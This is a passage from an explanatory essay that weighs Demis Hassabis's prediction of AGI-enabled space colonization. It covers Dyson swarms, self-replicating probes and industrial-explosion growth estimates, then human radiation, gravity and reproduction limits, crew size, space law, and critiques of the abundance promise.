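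A finished swarm would also need maintenance. Collectors on crossing orbits collide, and the fragments hit other collectors. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, finds that collisions would grind down an unsteered swarm in the inner Solar System, though slowly if its builders had arranged it well. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) describes remedies such as using a few very large reflectors that hold their positions without steering, or stacking orbits in parallel planes so that they don't cross. Armstrong and Sandberg have the collectors steer themselves, since they would have ample power to do so.

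### Six hours of sunlight

Guns or lasers near the Sun, powered by the swarm, then launch self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from material they find. The launchers provide the acceleration, so a probe carries fuel only for stopping. The replicator, the part that has to arrive, weighs 30 grams in the main design, including its AI and manipulator arms. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this weight by analogy with an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a large tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns.

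| How the probe stops | Launch mass | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time the swarm needs to power every launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| No rocket; the expansion of the universe slows it | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

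The six hours in the title are for the fusion case, which takes 1.4 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules. The times allow for sending more than one probe to each galaxy, two at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, because a grain of dust can destroy a probe moving that fast.

The six-hour figure in the title of "Eternity in Six Hours" assumes a replicator the size of an acorn. As an upper limit, Armstrong and Sandberg use a 500-tonne design that Robert Freitas published in 1980. It rests on much more cautious assumptions and would need 500 years to copy itself. With that replicator, the six hours become 11,400 years. They consider dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable parts of the plan. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assumed, probes would struggle to get beyond the nearest galaxies.

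Hassabis spoke only of this galaxy, which is easier to colonize than others. Lower speeds are enough, and the swarm could aim at stars directly instead of sending probes from each star to the next, so two or three generations of replicators would reach nearly every star. Most of the time would then be spent traveling. At half the speed of light, a probe needs about 150,000 years to reach the far side of the Milky Way, so even within this galaxy, only the departure could be quick. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) collects earlier calculations, which gave between 4 million and 300 million years for filling the galaxy.

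### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, tried to estimate how soon machines could do such work. They describe three stages. First, AI gives each human worker expert direction, and physical output could rise about tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories, whose total stock doubles about once a year even with today's physical technology. In the last stage, machines that build things atom by atom copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill defend the same sequence in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, including doubling times as short as a week.

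The weekly figure is based on biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply that fast, but Epoch AI considers this weak evidence about what AI could build. Flies also start with food that other organisms have already made.

The yearly figure has much better support. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the aluminium bought by aircraft makers. He used a method of the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate how fast the whole system could expand if it bought robots and computer chips instead of hiring people. In his calculation, output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years with construction time included. He assumes AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, but no new technology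 or superintelligence.

Today's economy grows much more slowly because it can't manufacture workers. An extra factory is useless without staff, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks, so investors would have a strong reason to build more. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. Growth would start more slowly because there are few robots to begin with. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

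He answers three common objections. Mining is about 1% of output, so even a steep rise in ore prices would slow growth only a little. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it until production had grown twentyfold. Governments could ban the robots, but any country that allowed them would be far richer within a few years. This last reply is the weakest, because people sometimes give up profitable technologies, and he concedes that regulation would slow things down.

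Binder argues that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. But in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), the engineer Alex Ellery of Carleton University in Canada argues that current large language models suit the human social world but lack the link between sensing and moving that a machine needs in unknown surroundings. Since Binder defines AGI by what it can do, this limitation would delay the explosion he describes without refuting the calculation.

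### Counting the doublings

People use about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Sun puts out 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. One percent of the Sun's output is therefore about 190 billion times what people use now. Energy use would have to double about 37.5 times to reach that level, which would take 37 or 38 years if it doubled every year and about 187 years if it doubled every five.

| Power | Doublings from present use | Time, doubling every year | Time, doubling every five years |
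|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs | 6 | 6 years | 30 years |
| A millionth of the Sun's output | 24 | 24 years | 121 years |
| 1% of the Sun's output | 37.5 | 37 to 38 years | 187 years |
| All of the Sun's output | 44 | 44 years | 221 years |

Hassabis allowed 50 years for Dyson spheres, a period that ends in 2076. If the doublings began in 2035, the latest year in his range for AGI, they would have to occur about every 13 months without interruption to reach even one percent of the Sun's output by 2076. That is close to the yearly rate from the input-output tables. His timeline is therefore consistent with the industrial explosion argument, but it depends on nearly all of that argument being right.

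Growth on Earth runs into trouble at the first row of the table, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. After six doublings, this heat would warm the planet about as strongly as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far, and every further doubling would double the effect. Solar panels on the ground largely avoid this problem, because they use sunlight that would have arrived anyway, but fusion plants do not. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman considers waste heat the hardest of the Earth's limits to engineer around, and expects it to push industry into space, where sunlight and minerals are more plentiful.

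So more than 30 of the 37.5 doublings have to happen off Earth. The yearly rate comes from a country that already has mines, roads, chip factories, air and water. Nobody has shown that it would hold on Mercury, where the first machines would have none of these. Growth would probably have to start again from a small base, at an unknown rate.

### Can a machine copy itself?

Nobody has yet built a machine that makes a working copy of itself from raw material. The closest devices assemble copies from parts that people have made. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) designed a small spacecraft using current and near-term technology and estimated that it could reproduce 70% of its mass. It would have to bring the microchips and other small electronics for its copies from Earth.

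To multiply quickly, the machines would have to make practically everything themselves. If they could make only 70 percent of their own mass, a thousand copies would still need parts from Earth weighing as much as 300 whole probes, so growth would be no faster than the deliveries. A Dyson swarm made from half of Mercury would need about 165 trillion tonnes of imports even if they made up only a millionth of its mass.

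Ellery's group is working on the missing parts. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025) reports a motor with 3D-printed components. The researchers assembled it by hand, and it performed poorly because they couldn't pack the copper coils tightly enough. Electronics are even harder to make. In the Space.com article *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, Ellery says that making solid-state electronics on the Moon would be "virtually impossible" and proposes vacuum tubes instead. Tubes could control a motor, but a modern AI chip has around 100 billion transistors, so a machine that can make only tubes cannot reproduce the AI that directs it. Imported chips might be enough for a while on the Moon, but machines at another star would run out of them.

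Armstrong and Sandberg reply that living things already replicate themselves. Bacteria and oak trees make copies from simple ingredients, so physics permits it. But this gives little idea of how long engineers would need to build a machine that does the same, because an acorn grows in soil with air and water and doesn't have to make computers. The only thing people have built so far that can reproduce all its own machinery is an industrial economy, which has hundreds of industries with people working in every one. Engineers would have to shrink all of this to fit on rockets.

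AGI would probably help. Borgue and Hein saw the limits of AI as a main obstacle because no system at the time could run mines and factories without people, and they thought landing and navigating independently might require AGI. AGI would remove that obstacle and might also find simpler ways to make the chips. But Epoch AI points out that almost nobody has worked out how hard it would be for a given number of AI workers with given abilities to build a replicating probe or a Dyson swarm. The closest example it found is Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with plenty of robots could double within weeks. Nobody has made such an estimate for a factory on Mercury, and one would do more to settle the question than another forecast of AI's abilities.

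### Copying errors and scarce elements

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that self-replicating probes may get worse with each generation, because slightly inaccurate machines make slightly worse machines even if the software stays perfect. In his simple model, each generation loses 5% of its function, and replication stops after 45 generations, when only 10% is left. With stars five light-years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light-years from home. The model assumes that quality keeps falling, and Kowald chose the 5% for illustration. He accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids the problem, as living cells do. He doubts that they would bother, since a less accurate probe copies itself faster and nobody alive at the launch would see the distant stars.

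Ellery answers that error-correcting codes can protect the blueprint, and that precise measurement and calibration can keep the machinery accurate. Aiming directly at distant stars would also help, because two or three generations are too few for much decay. The swarm at Mercury is more vulnerable. If each machine made two copies and then wore out, 55 doublings would take 55 generations, and under Kowald's model the work would stop before the swarm was complete. If each made several hundred copies, six generations would be enough. Durable machines that copy themselves many times would therefore be much safer than quick, disposable ones.

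Whether Mercury has enough rare elements also depends on the size of the replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that the planet may lack some of the elements needed in bulk, in which case the machines would have to mine elsewhere. They estimate that it holds about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms of uranium. That is enough for their fission probes, which would weigh about 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> kilograms in total, most of it fuel, even though the rockets need uranium-235, which is less than 1% of natural uranium. With 500-tonne replicators, the same fleet would need more than 10<sup>20</sup> kilograms, tens of thousands of times all the uranium in Mercury, so the fission version needs a replicator close to the size of an acorn. The paper estimates that launching the fleet with 500-tonne replicators would take 938 years, but this counts only the energy required.

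The replies are more convincing for industry on a smaller scale. Binder argues in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier to growth, and Ellery thinks a replicator could build a simple nuclear reactor from lunar material.

### Who would travel?

A 30-gram replicator could not carry a person, but it might carry a great many minds if minds can run on computers. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a gram of diamond, using two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros, could hold all the world's data and the population of Britain, at 100 terabytes per brain. In his talk, Armstrong extended this to the whole population of the Earth and suggested compressing some of the minds. Compression would be necessary because eight billion brains at 100 terabytes each would fill about 130 grams of diamond, more than four times the weight of the replicator.

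Storing a copy of a human brain would be easier than making one. Nobody knows how to read a brain in enough detail to copy it, or whether the copy would be conscious. Even if it were, many people would say that the original person had died on Earth.

Frozen embryos would come closer to what most people mean by humans. An embryo weighs almost nothing, and the machines could build a habitat before thawing it. They would need an artificial womb that works from the beginning of pregnancy to birth, which nobody has built, and they would have to bring up the first children without human adults. If this succeeded, people would live at another star and could raise children there, though nobody would have travelled there in the ordinary sense. It is far from clear that creating children in that position would be right.

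Living passengers are possible in principle too. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a ship with human couples, life support and a factory counts as a self-replicating probe. They reject the idea because the ship would weigh thousands of tonnes, accelerate slowly and have many social problems. Armstrong adds that it could copy itself only as fast as people have children. Their figures imply that a full swarm could supply the energy to launch a 500-tonne payload, along with the fuel to stop it from half the speed of light, in about two minutes, so energy would not be the main difficulty. But at an acceleration that people find comfortable, reaching that speed would take more than half a year, and the launcher would have to keep pushing the ship for about a seventh of a light-year.

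Ellery expects self-replicating probes to go first and survey the destinations. People would follow in much slower "worldships", in which generations would live and die on the way. Replicating machines would build the ships and the habitats waiting for them. On this view, human settlement would have a separate and much longer timetable, and would happen only if people wanted it. A society that had already sent probes would have data from other stars and fewer reasons to send people.

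Whether people or only machines spread through space also matters to the moral case. Ellery repeats an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that about 10<sup>14</sup> potential human lives are lost for every second of delay in colonizing the local supercluster of galaxies. The estimate counts people who would live at the destinations, so machines that only mined and copied themselves would add nothing to it, however far they spread.

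Hassabis's claim in WIRED was about humans. Even if self-replicating machines reached every star, the claim would be true only if people in some form went with them or came after them. His remark to Fridman about bringing consciousness to the universe is easier to satisfy, since conscious machines would be enough.

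## The case that human bodies and settlements set the pace

Hassabis told WIRED that people will travel to the stars, but they would also have to stay healthy and raise children there. Some critics expect working out how to do this to take much longer than building the ships. The best-known version of their argument is *A City on Mars* (2023) by Kelly Weinersmith, a behavioural ecologist, and her husband Zach, a cartoonist. Zach Weinersmith told 80,000 Hours that they began as enthusiasts. Launch prices had fallen by about three-quarters in ten years, and the couple planned a guide to the settlements they expected to follow soon. About two years into the research, they had found so many unsolved problems that they reversed the book's thesis.

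The Weinersmiths don't dispute that launches are getting cheaper, but they argue that rockets were only the most visible obstacle and that hardly anybody is paying for research on the others. In Scientific American's *Can We Even Have Babies in Space?*, Kelly Weinersmith proposes running a research station on the Moon for a couple of decades first. She neither expects nor wants people to settle space in her lifetime. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *A City on Mars*, the couple think the obstacles will probably take centuries to overcome.

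### Radiation on a trip to Mars

Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field stop most cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach the Solar System from exploded stars. Space agencies measure radiation exposure in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that accounts for how much each kind of radiation harms the body. NASA limits an astronaut to 600 mSv over a career. According to *First evaluation of wearable radiation protection for human deep space exploration*, this limit keeps the estimated risk of dying from the exposure below 3 percent.

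In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculated a dose of about 980 mSv for an 860-day Mars trip, including 500 days on the surface. The calculation used measurements from the Curiosity rover's flight and landing site. Turyshev warns that a detector reading is not quite the same quantity as NASA's limit, which depends on the dose to each organ. But Ramos, Carante and colleagues (2023), using a separate computer model in *A Mission to Mars*, also estimated more than 600 mSv for a 650-day mission when the Sun is quiet, according to *Radiation Damage in Biomolecules and Cells 3.0*.

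| Exposure | Approximate dose |
|---|---|
| One year on Earth, from natural sources | 2.4 mSv |
| One year on the surface of Mars, without shielding | 232 mSv |
| NASA's limit for a career | 600 mSv |
| The 860-day trip to Mars and back | 980 mSv |
| 50 years on Mars under about 6.3 tonnes of soil per square metre | 500 mSv |
| 50 years on Mars without shielding | 11,600 mSv |

The radiation dose depends heavily on the departure date, because an active Sun keeps many cosmic rays out of the Solar System. Detectors on Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon, measured 1.18 mSv a day, which scales to about 2 mSv at the quietest point of the solar cycle and 0.6 mSv at the most active. Over 360 days of flight, the total would be roughly 720 mSv at the quietest point and 220 mSv at the most active. But an active Sun also produces more storms. One like the storm of October 1989 would use up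 36.5 percent of an astronaut's career radiation limit inside the same capsule, or 23 percent with a protective vest.

Radiation is therefore a weak argument against sending adult explorers. If risk is proportional to dose, 980 mSv carries up to a 5 percent risk of death, and plenty of people would volunteer at that risk. Radiation is a much stronger argument against raising children on the surface without protection, because they would exceed NASA's career limit before they turned three.

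Settlers could shield themselves from radiation with Martian soil. Turyshev calculates that about 63,000 tonnes per hectare would cut the dose to 10 mSv a year. Shielding 1,000 residents with 25 square metres of indoor space each would take 157,000 tonnes, which machines moving 100 tonnes a day could pile up in 4.3 years. Under a somewhat thicker roof, residents could spend about 45 minutes a day outside and stay within the same dose. Robots would have to do most of the outdoor work, and better AI would help with that.

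### Bones, muscles and eyes

Astronauts on the space station lose 1 to 1.5 percent of their bone density a month, by the Weinersmiths' figures, despite exercising for hours every day. In one study that Turyshev describes, nine of 17 astronauts had not fully recovered their shin bone density a year after landing. In another, the eyeballs of 11 astronauts shortened by an average of 0.08 millimetres in about six months, and most of that change remained a year later.

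Nobody knows whether gravity on Mars, which is 38 percent of Earth's, is enough to keep settlers healthy. The longest anyone has lived in partial gravity is about three days, on the Moon in 1972. The best evidence comes from mice in centrifuges on the space station. Mice at 33 percent of Earth's gravity lost some muscle, while mice at 67 percent kept their strength and the normal mix of muscle fibres. Mars is much closer to the lower figure. After less than four weeks at the Moon's gravity, mice had nearly 30 percent less spongy bone near the knee than mice on the ground.

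The strongest reply is to build a spinning station, which presses people against its outer wall. If the wall is 224 metres from the centre, two turns a minute gives them their full Earth weight. Zach Weinersmith isn't optimistic about such stations. He imagines huge structures made of material from the Moon or asteroids, and thinks anybody who needs one has admitted that settlement is even harder than living on Mars.

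Turyshev's calculations make the first step look much easier. Two 100-tonne cabins could circle each other at the ends of long supports. The supports would weigh less than two tonnes in the ideal case, and spinning up the cabins would take about 61 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric car's battery holds. Joints and safety margins would add a lot of weight, and nobody has flown such a station with people aboard. Still, Turyshev considers trials with a crew realistic within 10 to 20 years. Drugs might also help, and Zach Weinersmith grants that AI could find one that stops bone and muscle loss, if such a drug exists.

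### Pregnancy in low gravity

The evidence is thinnest on human reproduction. No woman has been pregnant during a space mission, and no mammal is known to have gone from conception to birth in space. A systematic review that Turyshev cites found 16 relevant studies of people in real or simulated space conditions, and most measured things like hormones, menstrual cycles and sperm.

Animal experiments in space have covered separate parts of reproduction. *Effects of gravity, microgravity or microgravity simulation on early mouse embryogenesis* (Ruden and Rappolee, 2024) reviews two in which mouse embryos began to develop normally over a few days in orbit. Researchers have also flown pregnant rats for part of their pregnancies. In December 2025, a mouse that had spent two weeks on China's space station gave birth to nine pups, of which six survived, according to VICE's *A Mouse Just Had Babies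 After Going to Space*. She gave birth 26 days after landing, and a mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, so she must have conceived on Earth. The birth shows that two weeks in orbit did not make her infertile.

A study published in June 2026 is more worrying. Female mice that spent 42 days on the space station later had about as many young as mice that had stayed on Earth, but their children and grandchildren had fewer and smaller litters, according to Live Science's *Spaceflight may harm the reproductive system of astronauts' kids and grandkids*. Weightlessness, radiation or the stress of launch and landing could have caused the effect, and the mice were weightless, unlike settlers on Mars, so the result is weak evidence about reproduction there.

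Doctors could use *in vitro* fertilization if conception proved difficult, and *Technologized Reproduction in Space* makes an ethical case for assisted reproduction. But assisted reproduction would not help with the pregnancy itself, or with a child whose bones and balance develop in a third of Earth's gravity.

A rotating station with thick walls would help with both. Mother and child would live in nearly the same conditions as on Earth, with much less reason to expect harm. But if rotation proves necessary, families would have to live in orbit or in giant centrifuges. On Mars, a centrifuge turning twice a minute would need a radius of about 207 metres and floors tilted at 68 degrees to give people their Earth weight.

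The Weinersmiths' objection is partly ethical. They don't object to adults who understand the risks signing up for a Moon base, but Zach Weinersmith compares having children in untested conditions to a couple having babies at Chernobyl to see if it works. The comparison is fair because the parents would have a safe alternative and the child might have no way to leave. The child's lack of consent can't be the whole problem, since people are always born into circumstances that somebody else chose.

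### Two years inside Biosphere 2

A settlement also has to supply its own air, water and food. The largest test so far was Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse in Arizona that covered 3.14 acres (about 1.3 hectares). It contained a small rainforest, a desert, an ocean and half an acre of intensive farmland. Eight people entered in September 1991 and came out two years later.

Oxygen levels began to fall soon after the crew went in. Microbes in the rich soil consumed oxygen faster than the plants could replace it, and gave off carbon dioxide. The plants should have turned that carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the building's concrete absorbed much of it first. Oxygen fell from 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent in 16 months, which is like living at 4,000 metres, and the crew had trouble climbing stairs. The managers finally piped in oxygen from outside.

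Food was also short. The crew spent most of their time, six days a week, growing and preparing it, but the women still lost about 10 percent of their body weight and the men about 18 percent. Their bean crop failed, so they ate beans meant for the goats. Cockroaches and scorpions had come in by accident. After a year, the crew had split into two groups of four that no longer spoke to each other.

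Zach Weinersmith, who loves the project, says it basically worked. Eight people lived for two years mostly on what grew around them, and a second crew could have corrected many of the mistakes. The second run ended early because of money and quarrels over management, and nobody has tried anything as big since. The research still needs decades of repeated runs, which can't be rushed because an ecosystem moves, as Weinersmith puts it, "at the speed of saplings."

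At the same area per person, Elon Musk's proposed city of a million people on Mars would need about 1,600 square kilometres of greenhouse, twice the size of Singapore. That is probably far too high, since Turyshev allows 50 square metres of crops per person under bright lamps, or 50 square kilometres for the whole city. The lamps alone would use 6.7 kilowatts per person on average, because less than 2 percent of the electricity ends up as food. Hassabis's cheap energy would therefore help a good deal with farming, if it were cheap on Mars.

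Smaller experiments have also gone better. In China's Lunar Palace, volunteers recycled 98.2 percent of their materials for 370 days, including all the oxygen and water. A settlement on Mars wouldn't have to match that, because it could use Martian ice and air to replace what it lost. A settlement of 1,000 people would need only about five tonnes of new nitrogen a year.

Small systems leave little time for repairs. If the air equipment failed in a sealed space of 100,000 cubic metres, 1,000 people would raise carbon dioxide to ten times its normal level in about 16 hours. Machines can remove the gas without waiting for plants, but they wear out. Turyshev's settlement has 30 tonnes of equipment per resident and has to replace about 1.5 tonnes of it each year. At that rate, the crew of a ship with no deliveries for 200 years would have to rebuild all its equipment about ten times. Keeping a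 starship's air breathable therefore requires a small factory that can make all its own parts, an unsolved problem that the self-replicating probe also depends on.

### How many people have to go?

Estimates of the smallest viable crew range from about a hundred to tens of thousands, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about who has children with whom. In a small group, everybody eventually becomes related. Geneticists measure this with the inbreeding coefficient F, the chance that a child inherits two copies of the same ancestral gene. After G generations with N breeding adults,

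F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2N))<sup>G</sup>

For comparison, F is 6.25 percent for the child of first cousins whose families are otherwise unrelated. The formula gives these minimum numbers of breeding adults, with 25 years to a generation:

| Length of voyage | To keep F below 5% | To keep F below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 generations, 200 years | about 80 | about 400 |
| 40 generations, 1,000 years | about 390 | about 1,990 |

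The formula assumes unrelated founders, equal numbers of men and women, and no large differences in family size. Real groups don't fully meet these conditions, and they include children and old people, so the whole crew has to be larger than the number it gives. Turyshev therefore declines to give a universal minimum, and neither 5 percent nor 1 percent is a medical safety limit.

The anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended a crew of about 40,000 in 2014, partly to leave enough survivors after a disaster. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year voyage to Proxima Centauri and found that 98 people could be enough. Their simulated crew followed strict rules about how many children to have and with whom, and a number that low is possible only if somebody enforces such rules for thousands of years.

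Frozen sperm and embryos would reduce the number of travelers needed for genetic diversity, since they can carry the genes of many people who stay at home. Mouse sperm that spent nearly six years freeze-dried on the space station produced healthy pups on Earth. With a good freezer, the size of the crew probably wouldn't depend on genetics.

Labour would probably set the minimum size of a settlement. Staffing one job around the clock takes about five full-time workers, so a few hundred people can't fill many specialized jobs. Zach Weinersmith thinks a Mars settlement that could survive the loss of Earth would need around a million people, and perhaps far more, because modern goods such as microchips depend on a worldwide economy. AGI would weaken this argument more than any other in the book. If machines could do the work of surgeons and chipmakers, the settlement would need far fewer people,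 but it would still need a chip factory.

### Robinson on starships

The Weinersmiths write mainly about the Moon and Mars. The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson makes a similar argument about other stars in Scientific American's *What Will It Take for Humans to Colonize the Milky Way?*. He takes Tau Ceti, about 12 light-years away, as his example, and expects a voyage to last centuries. (He writes that it is 100 billion times farther away than the Moon. The real figure is about 300 million, which doesn't affect his argument.)

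Robinson argues that a spaceship is too poor an environment for so long a trip, so the travellers would need an ark with a complete ecosystem. Small ecosystems are unstable, but a bigger ark would be heavier and need more fuel to slow down at the other end, so perhaps no size would work.

This dilemma is weaker than it looks. At a given speed, an ark twice as heavy needs twice as much fuel, so size alone doesn't make the voyage impossible. Anyone with the energy supply that Armstrong and Sandberg imagine could choose the big ark. However, the ship would also need heavy shielding, because at the radiation rate Curiosity measured in flight, the crew's dose each year would exceed NASA's limit for a whole career.

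Robinson is more persuasive about life on board. The crew would have to limit its numbers and fill every essential job, so people could not freely choose whether to have children or what work to do. He expects something like a totalitarian state. The volunteers would have accepted this, but their descendants would be, in effect, laboratory animals with no way out. AI could make the work voluntary by taking over the essential jobs, but the limit on births would remain because AI could not make the ship bigger.

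Robinson's novel *Aurora*, about a starship whose ecosystem slowly breaks down, goes further. According to one passage, no starship voyage will work. Baxter, Benford and Miller (2015), two of them science fiction writers, replied that such a strong statement needs a powerful and consistent argument, even in fiction. They are right that one ship's failure doesn't prove that every ship would fail. In the essay, Robinson makes the weaker claim that the project is extremely difficult and has very poor chances, but is not impossible.

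He sets three conditions before anyone leaves: a sustainable civilization on Earth, long practice in an ark that orbits the Sun, and robotic exploration of nearby planetary systems. He expects the preparation to take several centuries. The exploration could take less time. A probe at half the speed of light would reach Tau Ceti in 24 years, and its pictures would take another 12 to come back, for a total of 36. Greater intelligence could not reduce that total below 24 years, because neither the probe nor the pictures can travel faster than light.

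### Who may own the land

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allows countries to build bases on the Moon, Mars and other celestial bodies, but forbids them to claim territory there by declaration, use or occupation. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

The treaty doesn't clearly settle who owns what a miner digs up. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own and sell such material, and several other countries have followed. Opponents reply that taking all the ice from a crater is hard to distinguish from taking the crater. It is also unclear how a permanent town would give its residents secure rights to their homes if no country can own the land.

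Zach Weinersmith fears a scramble among nuclear powers for the few good sites, such as the dark craters that hold ice at the Moon's poles. In a review of *A City on Mars*, Foust finds this hard to accept and considers the policy sections the weakest in the book. The treaty's members can also amend it, or leave it a year after giving notice. The treaty seems more likely to affect which settlements get built and who builds them than to prevent settlement.

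### Trials that take a generation

Faster engineering would remove some of these obstacles. An AGI could design the rotating cabins and direct the machines that pile soil on the roofs. It could help least with reproduction, because greater intelligence would not shorten a nine-month pregnancy or a childhood of about 18 years.

Even the mouse experiments would be large. Turyshev sketches a design, covering six gravity levels and both sexes, that needs 828 animals before allowing for losses. Rare problems take many births to find. If 300 births in a row show no sign of a particular problem, doctors can be reasonably confident only that it affects fewer than about one birth in a hundred.

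If a suitable centrifuge were already in orbit in 2030, researchers could follow several generations of mice in about two years. Two generations of monkeys would then take about ten years, until 2042. The first children conceived after that would be old enough to have children in the 2060s, and nobody would know until then whether people can keep a population going in low gravity. Researchers could shorten the schedule by overlapping the stages, or by skipping the monkeys if they were willing to take more risk with the children.

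AI might shorten this by predicting the results. Zach Weinersmith accepts that some of the book would be wrong if AI changed everything within 20 years, but he finds it hard to imagine giving a pregnant woman a new drug because it appeared safe in a simulation. The simulation would also need training data, as AlphaFold did, and no mammal is known to have grown from conception to adulthood in Martian gravity.

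These trials need not delay bases staffed by adults. Turyshev considers habitats supplied from Earth realistic within 10 to 20 years if funding continues, though a first crewed Mars expedition in that time would be optimistic. He writes that a population that could renew itself without Earth "cannot yet be dated".

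## The case that the promise misleads the public

Some critics would object to Hassabis's promise even if engineers and doctors could solve every problem described so far. They think it hides the question of who will benefit, serves the companies that build AI, or advertises something dangerous. Some of these arguments don't count against the prediction itself, which could come true even if AI companies profit from it or pursuing it is foolish.

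### Answers and resolve

Levy objected to the promise of abundance during the WIRED interview. He told Hassabis that rich countries already have plenty and share it badly, and that solving big problems takes resolve more than answers. People know how to deal with climate change but don't do it, he argued, so an AGI that told them how would not help much.

Hassabis agreed about the past but expected abundance to change how people behave. For example, he said, removing salt from seawater takes a lot of energy, so free energy from fusion would end the water shortage and the competition for water. He hoped people would become less selfish as a result. He also wanted philosophers and social scientists to help society shift to non-zero-sum thinking.

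The water example supports Levy more than Hassabis. A modern desalination plant uses about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity per cubic metre, which costs roughly 18 cents at $50 per megawatt-hour. Desalinated water usually costs between 50 cents and a dollar per cubic metre in total, so free electricity would cut the price by between a sixth and a third. A person needs about 50 litres a day for drinking, cooking and washing, and the electricity to desalinate that much costs about $3 a year. Around two billion people have no safe water at home, but most of them lack pipes, pumps and a government that maintains them.

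Farming needs far more water, so energy matters more there. Growing a tonne of wheat takes about 1,000 cubic metres. Even with free electricity, desalinating that much would cost more than $300, which is more than the wheat usually sells for.

Hassabis could have given a better answer about climate change. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s, and people who would never have made a sacrifice for the climate bought them because they were cheap. A good enough invention can therefore reduce the resolve needed to solve a problem. But this works only when the solution also benefits the person who pays for it, and the owner of an asteroid mine gains nothing comparable by giving half of it away.

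The sociologist James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that people will fight over the new wealth. The economist Kaushik Basu argues in *Why artificial general intelligence poses structural risks to society* that AGI could raise living standards enormously but also sharply reduce the demand for human labour, which could lead to unemployment, unrest and conflict. Workers can bargain today because employers need them. If machines did the work, most people would have less power to demand a share of the new wealth.

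Hassabis has since come closer to this view. In July 2026 he wrote in an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that a "post-scarcity world" would raise questions about economic models and human purpose. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports him as saying that society as a whole, not just technologists, would have to settle them. The DeepMind Institute, a new platform for essays on AGI that he helps to direct, has also published an evaluation by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas of eleven policies for managing the economic disruption. This is a reasonable start, but how to share the abundance is still an unsolved problem, and readers would not learn that from the phrase "radical abundance".

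Levy and Hughes cast doubt on Hassabis's promise of an "era of maximum human flourishing", but not on his promise of space travel. If a few owners kept most of the new wealth, there would be no such era, but starships could still leave Earth. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969 while millions of Americans were poor, and the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led a protest about this at the launch site. A very unequal world might even build a starship sooner, because one rich person could decide to pay for it.

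### Who gains from the promise

Hassabis was running a company that sells AI when he made the prediction, and Wilkins thinks this explains much about it. In his account, technology executives borrow ideas from science fiction, use terms nobody has defined properly, and attach an arbitrary date. He makes the same complaint about predictions of doom, which he thinks companies use to persuade lawmakers to let them do as they like. He also asks why technology billionaires don't skip AGI and spend their fortunes on creating abundance directly.

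Sharing out billionaires' wealth would not create abundance on the scale that Hassabis means. Forbes put the combined wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion in 2025. Shared equally, that would give everyone a single payment of about $2,000, and most of the wealth is company shares that would lose value if the owners all sold at the same time. A much smaller sum could greatly help the very poorest people, so Wilkins is right that they need not wait for AGI. But Hassabis is right that radical abundance for eight billion people would require far more production.

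Another part of Wilkins's case is weaker now than when he made it. He cited researchers at Apple who had found that companies were exaggerating the abilities of "reasoning" models, and he wrote that most experts considered AGI within a year far-fetched. AGI did not arrive within that year, but AI models have since supplied the technical details of a proof that overturned a 59-year-old conjecture about plasma. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis and his fellow directors at the institute wrote in September 2026 that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks and that the directors expect those gaps to close soon. One of them, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, said it was too early to declare AGI achieved.

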